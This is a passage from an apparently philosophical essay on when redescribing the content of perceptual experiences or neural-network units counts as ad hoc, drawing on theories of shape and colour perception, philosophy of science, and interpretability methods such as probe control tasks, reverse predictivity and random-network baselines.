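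### Shapes that survive stretching

Green has a redescription too, but it replaces only part of what people thought vision represented. Shape properties differ in how much change they survive:

- *Metric* properties, such as being circular or square, survive turning an object or enlarging it evenly, but not stretching it in one direction.
- *Affine* properties, such as being a triangle or a parallelogram, survive stretching and shearing as well.
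- *Topological* properties, such as having a hole, survive any deformation that doesn't tear the object or join parts of it together.

Green proposes that experience represents these more abstract properties of objects and usually gets them right. On this view, experience also represents more exact properties that depend on the viewpoint, which could even be Thouless properties. Johnston's cylinders illustrate the advantage of this proposal. Misjudging the distance makes the cylinder look stretched or squashed in depth, which changes its apparent metric shape but not its affine shape. People at all three distances correctly saw a smoothly curved cylinder.

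One could make almost any perception accurate by describing its content vaguely enough, for example by saying only that it represents an object as having some shape. Green therefore needs evidence that vision represents abstract shape, and cites several kinds. People notice a change more easily if it adds a corner or makes a hole than if it alters only proportions (a metric change), even when experimenters match how much the two changes alter the image's pixels. Changes in abstract shape also disrupt the tracking of moving objects more. In the inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps animals recognise objects, they alter the responses of neurons more than metric changes of the same magnitude.

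An experiment by Phillips and colleagues tested accuracy directly. People saw pictures of a lumpy surface and placed dots on it. They did badly at marking the nearest and farthest points, which can change if the surface turns or stretches, but did well at marking the ridges and valleys, which remain when it stretches.

This is better evidence than a good fit between experience and some function, because the distinctions come from geometry, not from people's responses to the pictures. Someone who knew nothing about vision could sort the changes into metric and affine ones, and people could have turned out to notice both kinds equally well. Perception can also get abstract shape wrong, such as by missing a hole or taking a trapezoid for a triangle.

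Perhaps some later stage of vision represents abstract shape and experience doesn't. Green replies that a triangle looks more like a differently proportioned triangle than like a trapezoid, even when both differ from it by the same number of pixels, which would be hard to explain if experience represented only metric properties. But abstract shape doesn't explain changes in apparent size. A person who looks smaller at 10 metres than at 5 has the same abstract shape at both distances, so Green has to explain the change by the other, exact part of the content. If that part consists of Thouless properties, the objection from attention applies to it as well.

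### One angle, two looks

Hill and Green both look for contents that vision gets right. Masrour, in *Space Perception, Visual Dissonance, and the Fate of Standard Representationalism*, argues that finding them would create another problem.

If you make a V sign with two fingers pointing up and then tilt your hand so that they point away from you, the angle between the fingers stays the same, but according to Masrour it probably looks different. Masrour means that the angle itself, the one a protractor would measure, seems to change size, not just that the tilted hand makes a different picture on the retina.

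Masrour uses the V sign only as an illustration and doesn't know of any experiment on it. His evidence comes from studies such as one by John Foley in 1972, in which people saw a fixed point of light and moved two others until they seemed to form two right angles with equal sides. The angles they made were neither right angles nor equal to each other, so angles of different sizes can look the same in different positions. Foley's study provided few cues to depth, but Masrour notes that some later studies found similar effects in natural conditions. He concludes that the visual system tends to produce conflicting experiences of the same spatial property even when it is working as well as it can.

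Suppose an angle of 42° regularly causes experience A when tilted and experience B when upright. On a simple tracking theory, an experience represents what it varies with in ideal conditions, so A and B both represent 42° and both are accurate. But many tracking theorists, including Hill in earlier work, also hold that experiences with the same content must look the same. They can't hold both views if A and B look different.

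They might reply that A and B have different contents that are both true of the angle. A might represent it as between 39° and 43°, and B as between 41° and 45°, so both are accurate if the angle is 41°. Alternatively, A and B might represent two different Thouless properties, since a single angle can have several.

Masrour replies that these contents are compatible, but the experiences seem to conflict. Suppose one friend says that Jack's shirt is blue or white, and another says that it is blue or red. They have said different things, but nobody would think they disagreed. But someone who tilts a V sign feels that it can't be both of the sizes it seems to be. If how an experience seems depends on its content, compatible contents should not produce an impression of conflict.

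In discussing the Jastrow illusion, Green shows that positing many properties for perception to represent makes it hard to say that perception is ever mistaken. Masrour shows that it also fails to explain why people so often think that one of their perceptions must be mistaken. But Masrour's argument depends on the simple tracking theory. On Rubner's amended version, experience A or B (or both) may be a little wrong. Anyone who accepts reliable misrepresentation can explain the apparent conflict between the two experiences as a real one.

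### Blue, purple and green

With colour, the poor fit is different. An experience that occurs whenever a blue surface is present, and only then, fits blue surfaces perfectly. But a set of such experiences, one for each colour, may still fit badly if the similarities among the experiences don't match the similarities among the surfaces.

In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz uses a mismatch of this kind to argue against *tracking representationalism*, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on the external properties it tracks and thereby represents. For colour experience, the usual candidate for the tracked property is a type of *reflectance*, the proportion of light a surface reflects at each wavelength.

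Suppose that someone sees something blue, then something purple, then something green. The experience of blue is more like the experience of purple than it is like that of green. If the character of experiences comes from the properties they track, one would expect the blue reflectance to be more like the purple one. But it isn't, and if anything it is more like the green. (A typical blue surface reflects mostly short wavelengths and a green one mostly middle wavelengths, next to them in the spectrum. Purple surfaces reflect light from both ends.)

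Brain activity matches the experiences much better. Pautz cites Brouwer and Heeger, who found that similar colours evoke similar patterns of activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex. When they arranged the patterns by similarity, the result was a circle like the colour wheel, with blue nearer to purple than to green. Pautz reports the same contrast for smell, where similarities among experiences match patterns in the olfactory system but not the chemistry of the substances.

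Pautz takes this as evidence that what an experience is like depends on the brain and not on what the brain tracks. That conclusion would seriously undermine redescription, because it implies that no external property will fit. But a tracking theorist can accept all these findings and still say that people have picked the wrong external property.

### Hue magnitudes

Alex Byrne and David Hilbert respond to the problem of colour similarity in *Color Realism and Color Science* (2003) by redescribing what experience represents. They still hold that colours are types of reflectance, but they propose that experience represents a surface as having certain amounts of four *hue magnitudes*, which one can think of as reddishness, greenishness, yellowishness and bluishness. A purple surface has both reddishness and bluishness, a pure blue one has only bluishness, and a pure green one has only greenishness.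 So blue shares something with purple that it doesn't share with green.

The magnitudes are meant to be physical ones, which anybody with the right instruments could measure. The human eye has three types of colour receptor, the L, M and S cones, which are most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. In a simplified version, one shines a light with equal energy at all wavelengths on a surface, and works out how strongly the reflected light would stimulate each type of cone. The surface is reddish to the extent that L exceeds M, and greenish to the extent that M exceeds L. It is bluish to the extent that S exceeds the average of L and M, and yellowish to the extent that it falls short. Some invented surfaces show how this works:

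| Surface | L | M | S | Red or green (L − M) | Blue or yellow (S − average of L and M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 40 | 40 | 70 | 0 | 30 bluish |
| Purple | 55 | 35 | 65 | 20 reddish | 20 bluish |
| Green | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 greenish | 0 |

The findings about V4 don't count against this. If activity in V4 represents hue magnitudes, surfaces with similar magnitudes should evoke similar patterns there, and Brouwer and Heeger found that kind of order. Pautz can rightly reply that the brain explains the order of the colours without hue magnitudes, but that doesn't show that V4 isn't representing them.

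In *No problem*, Hilbert and Klein (2014) defend tracking theories more generally against Pautz. They try to undermine the motivation for some of his claims and examine one of his arguments in detail. They say that their reason for defending the tracking theory isn't that they believe it, although they find it plausible that experiences have contents about the external world. Their reply therefore leaves open whether the tracking theory is false for other reasons, and it doesn't directly support hue magnitudes.

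Such support would have to come from a definition that doesn't depend on how colours look. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ewald Hering observed that nothing looks reddish green or yellowish blue, and inferred that vision arranges colours along two opposed pairs of hues. Byrne and Hilbert therefore didn't invent the scheme to answer Pautz, but it came from how colours look, which is what they want to explain. The cone sensitivities are better in this respect, since scientists can measure them without asking what anything looks like.

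The simple formula gets some colours wrong. Light at the violet end of the spectrum looks reddish, although it stimulates L cones no more than M cones. Vision scientists account for this by having S cones contribute to reddishness too. One can do the same in the definition of the hue magnitudes and adjust the weights until the definition places pure blue, pure yellow and the other hues where people see them. The result is still a real property of surfaces. But this adjustment, much like Rubner's margin of 3°, fits the theory to the evidence, so the resulting agreement with experience no longer supports the theory.

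Hue magnitudes allow for perceptual error better than Thouless sizes do. They are defined in terms of light with equal energy at all wavelengths, regardless of the actual lighting in the room. By this definition, a white wall that looks pink under a red lamp has almost no reddishness, so the experience is wrong.

The difficulty is that people's eyes differ. Hill reports that men's and women's cones tend to differ in peak sensitivity, so they match colours differently. The same surface can be slightly reddish when calculated from one person's cones and slightly greenish when calculated from another's. If each person's experience represents the magnitudes that their own cones define, both are right, and disagreements about colour disappear, as the Jastrow illusion did. If there is one set of magnitudes for everybody, many people with healthy eyes see some colours slightly wrong all their lives.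 Byrne and Hilbert prefer to accept these errors, and allow that nobody may ever be able to tell who is making them.

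## What makes a revision ad hoc?

Some of the redescriptions so far have looked suspicious for much the same reason. Rubner took the 3° margin from the errors it was supposed to allow, and a defender of Hill would add attention to the function F only because it turned out to affect how large things look. People often call moves like these *ad hoc*, which is Latin for "for this". In everyday use, a hypothesis is ad hoc if someone introduces it just to deal with one awkward result.

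That describes a motive, but as Schindler (2018) points out in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, it doesn't explain what is wrong with the hypothesis itself. Philosophers of science disagree about that. Most of them have had theories about planets or light in mind, but their accounts also apply fairly well to claims about the contents of experiences or of neural networks.

### Barring monsters

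The closest parallel to redescription comes from mathematics. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. If a solid of this kind has V corners, E edges and F faces, it seems that

V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the corners minus the edges plus the faces equals 2. The teacher offers a proof that this holds for all polyhedra. A student called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the answer is 4.

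Delta, another student, rejects the hollow cube rather than the formula. Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface and the hollow cube is two surfaces, so it is a monster, not a polyhedron. Alpha then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which makes a single surface, and the answer is 3. Delta replies that in a polyhedron exactly two faces meet at each edge. Alpha offers a picture frame, for which the answer is 0, and Delta adds a requirement about the planes that cut through a polyhedron. Delta presents each new requirement as part of what "polyhedron" meant all along.

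Alpha suggests settling the matter for ever by defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. This is a joke, but Lakatos's footnotes show that mathematicians came close to it in earnest. In 1860 Baltzer proposed finding another name for solids that break the formula, and Schläfli refused to call a certain star-shaped solid genuine because it gave −6. (The same solid obeys the formula if one takes its faces to be 60 small triangles and not 12 interlocking stars, since 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Lakatos treats this as a separate manoeuvre, *monster-adjustment*.)

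Delta's method is *monster-barring*, which means changing the meaning of a word so that a counterexample no longer falls under it. Someone who redescribes a state similarly changes its content so that an error no longer counts as one. If a wolf counts as having a dog-like shape just when the unit fires, no counterexample can refute the claim that the unit represents that shape, and the claim is as empty as Alpha's mock definition.

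Changing a definition can still be a good idea. Lakatos notes that Delta's first definition, on which a polyhedron is a surface, suits mathematicians who are mainly interested in surfaces. The trouble is that Delta's only reason for each change is the latest counterexample.

One better response is to keep the definition of "polyhedron" and restrict the claim, for instance to solids without holes or dents, although this may give up more than necessary and doesn't explain why the formula fails elsewhere. Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof. Its first step is to imagine that the polyhedron is made of thin rubber, remove one face and stretch the rest flat. The theorem can be restricted to solids that allow this step, which excludes the hollow cube and the picture frame. This restriction comes from the reason the formula holds, and anyone can apply it to a new solid without counting corners.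 The equivalent for the unit would be to find out what in a picture makes it fire, and use that to predict which wolves should set it off.

### Revising after the fact

In the 1840s, Uranus was off the path that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They used the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an eighth had to be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. The revision saved a favourite theory and relied in detail on the data that didn't fit, yet people regard it as a triumph. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, concludes that revising a theory to deal with an anomaly is not wrong in itself. Any rule against it would exclude much of the best work in science.

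Worrall contrasts this with Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that a comet passed close to the Earth in biblical times, parted the Red Sea, and later became the planet Venus. Some peoples who kept good records at the time mentioned no such catastrophe. Velikovsky said that the shock had given them collective amnesia, and he attributed this amnesia to exactly the peoples whose records didn't mention the catastrophe.

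For Karl Popper, a hypothesis was ad hoc if nobody could test it except against the result that prompted it. The Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc, because astronomers could look for the planet, but the amnesia hypothesis was. "Dog, or one of these forty wolves" is also ad hoc as an account of what the unit represents. "Dog-like shape" is not, if people who haven't seen the unit's responses judge which shapes are dog-like.

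But Popper's test is too easy to pass. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, takes the hypothesis that Zeus lights up the sky with thunderbolts when he is angry and adds the claim that falling objects accelerate at about 9.81 m/s². The combination has plenty of testable content but explains lightning no better than the Zeus hypothesis alone. In the same way, one could attach any true statement about a network to a bad description of one of its units.

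Lakatos later proposed a stricter standard for a whole series of revisions. The series is *progressive* if the revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and *degenerating* if they only accommodate known results. Le Verrier also tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by a planet closer to the Sun, which he named Vulcan. This hypothesis was as testable as the one that led to Neptune's discovery, but nobody found Vulcan. A researcher who changes a description from "dog" to "dog-like fur" to "fur", each time after a failure and without predicting the next result, has a degenerating series, even if every description in it is testable.

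On Worrall's own account, data used to construct a hypothesis can't also support the general theory behind it. Given Newton's theory, the orbit of Uranus supports the claim that there is an eighth planet in a certain place. But the orbit doesn't support Newton's theory itself, because Adams and Le Verrier would have adjusted the hypothesized planet to suit whatever orbit they had found. The sighting of Neptune does support Newton's theory, because they hadn't used it to construct their hypothesis.

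This is the most helpful distinction in the literature for judging a redescription. Suppose a researcher assumes that the unit represents some single property. Given that assumption, the unit's response to wolves may well support "dog-like shape" over "dog". It doesn't support the assumption itself, since the researcher would have looked for a suitable property whatever the unit had fired on. The same goes for Hill. Someone who already holds that visual experience is mostly accurate can use the experiments on size as evidence that it represents Thouless sizes. They can't then use the good fit between experience and Thouless sizes as evidence that experience is mostly accurate.

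Outsiders often can't tell which data a scientist used to build a theory. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler argues that this gives successful predictions an advantage, because a scientist can't build a theory around results that nobody has yet. But he also notes that Worrall has two ideas that can lead to different verdicts. One depends on whether a scientist used the data, and the other on whether the theory has an adjustable part that the data could determine, regardless of the theory's history.

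### The price of an exception

Adjustable parts are also the theme of Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, but it will usually predict the next point badly, because some of its bends follow accidents in the data. This is *overfitting*. Forster and Sober draw on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a type of hypothesis will predict new data of the same kind. Apart from a scaling factor, the estimate is

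score = log-likelihood − *k*

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the hypothesis assigns to the data when its adjustable parameters are set to their best-fitting values, and *k* is the number of these parameters. Higher scores are better.

The invented unit fired on 90 of 100 dogs, 40 of 100 wolves and no cats. We can treat a description of the unit as a set of firing rates and ask how many different rates are worth including.

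| Separate firing rates for | Log-likelihood | *k* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs; all other animals | −132.6 | 2 | −134.6 |
| Dogs; wolves; cats | −99.8 | 3 | −102.8 |
| Dogs; cats; each individual wolf | −32.5 | 102 | −134.5 |

A separate rate for wolves is clearly worth its cost, so the wolf responses are more than noise in how the unit treats non-dogs. A separate rate for every wolf is not worth it, despite the much better fit. (Akaike's estimate is unreliable with so many adjustable numbers, so the last row is only a rough illustration.)

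Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a similar test for explanations of neural networks, based on the physicist David Deutsch's view that a good explanation is *hard to vary*. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits the underworld. Another goddess could replace Demeter, and the myth would predict the same winters. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is much harder to change without spoiling it.

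Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with the function

hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

Acc(*E*) is the probability of the data if explanation *E* is true, and *k*(*E*) measures how complex *E* is, for instance by the length of the shortest program that produces it. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of hv, so that no small edit improves the balance of accuracy and complexity.

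If *k* counts only firing rates, hv is the same as the score in the table, and the middle row is a local maximum. Merging wolves with cats lowers the score by about 32. Making an exception for one of the wolves that made the unit fire raises the log-likelihood by about 0.92 but adds a penalty of 1.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the idea to *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to break an activation down into a few "features" from a large dictionary. Some features have little effect on what the model does next, so they are in effect free parameters. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary without much justification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore suspect that many explanations based on sparse autoencoders are ad hoc, and they regard it as an open question how to make them hard to vary.

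The formula has some gaps. Replacing Demeter with an equally simple goddess leaves hv unchanged, so the myth could be at a local maximum unless every edit must strictly lower the score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also explain the idea partly in terms of success on new data, but Acc(*E*) covers only the data the explanation was fitted to.

A more basic problem for redescription is that neither this test nor Akaike's can show which firings are mistakes. One researcher says the unit represents dogs and is wrong about 40% of wolves. Another says it represents some property that 90% of these dogs and 40% of these wolves have, and is always right. Both descriptions assign the same probability to every firing, and neither is obviously more complex, so the tests can't decide between them, though they can show how many groups of pictures are worth distinguishing.

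### Parts that belong together

Votsis doubts that philosophers will ever agree on what "ad hoc" means, and focuses on one property that he thinks is always a fault. He calls it *monstrousness*, after Frankenstein's monster. A hypothesis is monstrous to the extent that its parts don't support each other. Two parts A and B are *disjointed* if they have no content in common, if learning that any piece of B is true doesn't change the probability of any piece of A, and if no further basic fact follows from the two together. To measure monstrousness, Votsis considers every way of dividing the hypothesis in two and takes the proportion of the resulting pairs that are disjointed. A hypothesis that combines claims about Zeus and falling objects is highly monstrous, because measuring a falling stone provides no evidence about Zeus.

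Votsis concedes that nobody can calculate this in practice, since it depends on objective probabilities we mostly don't know. But we can ask the question informally. If a researcher says the unit tracks dog-like outlines in daylight and fur at dusk, evidence about the outlines doesn't support the claim about fur. That could change if someone found that dim light blurs outlines in the network's early layers, leaving fur as the best clue. Similarly, adding attention and then adaptation to Hill's function F produces a monster unless there is some reason to expect both.

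Schindler wants reasons of this sort, but he looks for them in the surrounding theory. On his definition, a hypothesis H that someone introduces to save a theory T from some data is ad hoc if and only if

1. the data are evidence for H, and
2. neither T nor accepted background theories give good reason to believe H and not its opposite.

A reason is good only if the theory that provides it has empirical support. Schindler gives the example of Mercury and Venus, which never appear more than about 28° and 47° from the Sun, respectively. Ptolemy's followers accounted for this by fixing the centres of the two planets' smaller circles on a line between the Earth and the Sun, but nothing in their theory explained why the centres were there. In Copernicus's system, both planets go round the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they can't appear any farther from it.

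Under Schindler's definition, the Neptune hypothesis was never ad hoc, because Newton's theory gave good reason to expect another planet. On the popular view that a hypothesis is ad hoc as long as it lacks independent support, it was ad hoc until somebody saw the planet, but Schindler says there is no evidence that astronomers at the time thought so. Conversely, physicists had complained that the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, was arbitrary in several ways, and finding the Higgs particle didn't resolve those complaints.

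By Schindler's definition, letting S cones contribute to reddishness in the revised formula for hue magnitudes isn't ad hoc, because vision science provides some reason for it. But the exact weights are ad hoc if they come only from where people see pure blue and pure yellow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quantify this account as P(H) − P(H | *E*, *B*), where *E* is the original explanation and *B* the background theories. The value is positive only if *E* and *B* make H less likely. Schindler's version is stricter because it also counts H as ad hoc when *E* and *B* have no bearing on it.

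Schindler's account is less useful when the reason for a revision comes from the theory being challenged. Whenever a state turns out to track something unexpected, a tracking theory gives a reason to redescribe it, and the redescription coheres perfectly with the theory. Schindler can answer that the theory needs empirical support before its reasons count as good. That is fair, but it again raises Mendelovici's question of whether tracking theories have any evidence besides the cases redescribed in their terms.

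Background theories can also be wrong. Copernicus said that the stars don't seem to shift as the Earth moves because they are much farther away than anyone had thought. Schindler counts this claim as ad hoc because it clashed with the astronomy of the time, but he accepts that it was true. He treats being ad hoc as a fault to weigh against others, and one that scientists may have to tolerate when they have no better hypothesis.

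### A survey of scientists and philosophers

In *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, Hunt (2012) reviews several attempts to define "ad hoc" and concludes that the term is unhelpful because scientists apply it according to their individual aesthetic sense. Schindler surveyed 492 scientists (214 natural and 278 social) and 86 philosophers of science. Most thought that ad hoc hypotheses were acceptable in some circumstances, such as when they helped to develop a new theory, were testable or had no alternative. About a quarter of the scientists and a fifth of the philosophers said that nobody should ever use them.

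Schindler also told people that ad hoc hypotheses are ones introduced to save a theory from refutation, and asked by what other features one can recognise them. These are the proportions who agreed with each suggestion:

| The hypothesis … | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| has no independent empirical support | 60.3% | 59.6% | 67.5% |
| has many free parameters | 54.2% | 59.3% | 51.2% |
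| is not testable | 50.9% | 48.2% | 44.2% |
| doesn't cohere well with what we know | 43.5% | 40.0% | 39.5% |

Schindler's own view came last in every group. This doesn't refute it, since people can be poor at describing how they judge in practice, and those who chose to answer may be unusually interested in philosophy. Hunt is right that there is no agreed definition of "ad hoc", but few people in any group said that ad hoc hypotheses were nothing to worry about, which would be odd if the term only expressed taste. The overlapping answers suggest that people use it for several faults.

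### Dog ancestors and dog lookalikes

Two more accounts of the unit show how far these faults can come apart.

One researcher proposes that the unit fires on animals with a dog ancestor in the last ten generations, and that the 40 wolves have such an ancestor while the other 60 do not. This is a bold prediction that a genetics laboratory could check, but it fits badly with what we know. The network receives only pictures, and a wolf with one remote dog ancestor may look just like any other wolf.

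Another researcher proposes that the unit represents animals that look *enough like a dog*, without saying how much is enough. This fits very well with what we know, since wolves look like dogs and networks often respond in similar ways to similar pictures. But it predicts nothing new, because the researcher can wait to see whether the unit fires on foxes before deciding whether they look enough like dogs.

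By Popper's standard, the ancestry proposal is acceptable and the lookalike proposal is ad hoc. Lakatos would want to see the genetic results before calling the ancestry proposal progressive. Worrall would say that neither proposal yet gives us reason to think the unit represents a single property, but that good genetic results would, because nobody used them to construct the ancestry proposal. By Schindler's definition, unlike Popper's, the ancestry proposal is ad hoc even if it passes every genetic test, and the lookalike proposal is not, because background knowledge supports it. Votsis's test doesn't clearly count against either proposal, and we can't apply Akaike's to the lookalike proposal until we give "enough" a numerical value.

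The accounts answer different questions, so it would be a mistake to rely on only one. Schindler's is a good guide to which proposal to believe before more results come in, and most people would rightly favor the lookalikes. Worrall's is a better guide to whether a proposal has gained any support since someone thought of it, and so far neither proposal has.

The two researchers should also do different things next. If the genetic tests succeeded, it would be silly to dismiss them because nobody could explain them. The researcher who favours ancestry should look for a visible trace of it, such as coat colour, and if there were one, the unit would probably be responding to that trace and not to ancestry itself. The researcher who favours lookalikes has to make a prediction that could fail, for instance by having people rate how much various foxes resemble dogs and choosing a cut-off before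 running the pictures through the network.

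## How easily can some property be made to fit?

The researcher who thinks the dog unit responds to lookalikes has to choose a cut-off and make a prediction about foxes. If the prediction fails, the researcher can still reword the label, use different pictures, try another layer, replace a linear probe with a more flexible one, or lower the score that counts as a "yes". Five labels, two sets of pictures, ten layers, three kinds of probe and two cut-offs make 600 combinations, and a paper might mention only the one that worked.

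Choices like these are a normal part of the work. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose its probe by comparing three kinds of linear probe, three ways of collecting activations from a text, and every fifth layer of a language model. The paper reports keeping whatever gave the best AUROC across several domains.

Suppose that a researcher tries 20 redescriptions that have nothing to do with the unit, and that each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

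1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Trying fourteen redescriptions is enough to make a false success more likely than not. Similar redescriptions, like "fur" and "dog-like fur", tend to pass or fail together, so the true chance of a false success is usually lower. Readers can't correct for the number of tries if they don't know it.

If the researcher does report all 20, requiring each to pass at the 0.25% level brings the overall chance of a false success back to about 5%. Alternatively, the researcher can pick the best description on one set of pictures and test only that one on a fresh set. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses this second method in an experiment on whether a language model can locate a change that researchers make to its activations. The researchers chose the settings on two random seeds and scored them on a third. The same model's accuracy was 37.7% at one setting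 and 89.6% at another chosen to suit it. The researchers disclose that they picked the setting for their main analysis after looking at all the results.

Neither remedy helps if a description passes for an uninteresting reason. A flexible probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and it will also do well on held-out data that repeats the same words or breeds.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to detect when a probe has memorised its labels. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 labels such as "noun" and "verb". They made a *control task* by giving each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and keeping that label wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them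 must have memorised which label goes with which word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 units is nearly as accurate on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

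Researchers still use control tasks, and some adapt them to test a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe might do well just by detecting position. To check this, the researchers fitted control probes to labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they detect more than position.

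*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity, that accuracy on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its method, which prompts a language model for the answer instead of fitting a separate classifier, got 74.48% of the random labels right. That would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The researchers conclude that accuracy on random labels is not necessarily due to the probe alone. This seems right, because even a memorised label is only usable if the representation makes words easy to tell apart.

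Control tasks give some protection against a researcher who relabels the wolves that don't fit, one breed at a time. The new labels are then partly arbitrary, and a probe that can learn them can probably learn random ones too. But control tasks can't be used to decide between "dog" and "dog-like shape", because a linear probe might be highly selective for both.

### Random networks

An untrained network can also make real labels easy to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* reports that a multilayer probe got 97.1% of parts of speech right from a random baseline representation and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer.

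A result from October 2026 shows how general the problem is. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, consider a *feature map*, which is any function that turns an input into a list of numbers. The numbers might come from a trained network or from random formulas. Building on earlier work on random features, they show that if the list is long enough, some weighted sum of random features will give almost any reasonably smooth property of the input. To read out *k* properties with a mean squared error of at most ε, and a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

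*d* = *kK*²*R*² ÷ (εδ)

random features, where *K* limits how large each feature can be and *R* measures how complicated the properties are. The formula doesn't depend on anybody having designed the features with these properties in mind. A researcher with a rich enough network could therefore replace a failed label with any of a great many others and get a good linear probe each time. (The theorem says only that a suitable weighted sum exists. Finding it may take a lot of data.)

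Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two ways an accurate linear probe can arise. The network may be what they call a *linear world model* of the probed properties, meaning that those properties account for most of the variation among the activations, or the properties may be a small part of a large and mostly unrelated collection of features. They propose three diagnostics to tell these cases apart.

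The first, *reverse predictivity*, turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the properties. If *f*(*x*) is the activation for input *x*, and *z*(*x*) is the list of properties, then

*R*²rev = 1 − E‖*f*(*x*) − *Wz*(*x*) − μ‖² ÷ E‖*f*(*x*) − E*f*‖²

where E is an average over inputs, and *W* and μ are the weights and constants that give the best linear prediction. The result is the share of the activations' variance that the properties account for. As an invented example, suppose that an activation consists of 100 unrelated numbers with equal variance, and that one of them is exactly the property of interest. An ordinary probe recovers the property perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 0.01.

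*Spectral concentration* measures how well the properties predict the directions in which the activations vary most. With *r* independent properties, one uses the top *r* directions, rescaled to equal variance. The third diagnostic, *transfer to new conditions*, involves, for instance, fitting a probe on one kind of picture and testing it on pictures in another style.

To check the diagnostics, Kutluozen and colleagues simulated a case in which they knew the answer. They drew pairs of numbers at random, scrambled each pair with 256 random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small network. Some networks learned to recover the original pair and others had no training. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, encouraged some of the trained networks to give the pair a larger share of the variance. By a width of about 100 units, a linear probe worked almost perfectly on all of them. At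 1,024 units the results were:

| Network | Ordinary probe's *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained without it | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.71 |

Reverse predictivity separates trained from untrained networks most clearly. Spectral concentration and transfer separate them better when the networks are narrower. An untrained network with 64 units scores only 0.31 on spectral concentration, and the widest untrained networks come close to the trained result on transfer.

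Real networks fall in between. DINOv3, a vision model, encodes the positions of cartoon people and animals well enough for a linear probe to reach an *R*² of 0.88, but reverse predictivity is only 0.18. For an untrained copy, the scores are 0.33 and 0.02, although a better-tuned probe raises the first to 0.66. So training adds something, but a good probe score on its own greatly understates how much else the activations contain.

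All this assumes that a network encodes a property along straight lines, and a property faithfully encoded on a curved surface also scores low. Suppose that a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle, like the tip of the hand on a 24-hour clock. The point gives the exact time, yet predicting it from the hour with a linear fit gives a reverse *R*² of just 3/π², or about 0.30. If the researcher writes the time as two numbers, the sine and cosine of the hand's angle, reverse *R*² rises to 1, even though neither the network nor the property has changed. Kutluozen and colleagues found a similar effect in two of six comparisons on standard test sets, where how they encoded the properties determined whether the trained or the untrained network scored higher.

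A low score is reason to suspect, though not proof, that the revised label is just one of many properties that could be read from the representation. If two labels usually occur together, a high score doesn't show which one is right. Testing transfer to new conditions is more useful for that, provided the labels no longer occur together in those conditions.

### A dead salmon in a scanner

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. When the randomised model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, various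 components of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was favourable.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. It is harder to deal with results that are well above chance but no better than a random network would give. The paper therefore recommends testing any explanation against explicit alternatives. One resets the network's weights at random *B* times, repeats the whole analysis on each copy, and computes

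*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) ÷ (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even this cheap version can pass the usual 5% threshold.

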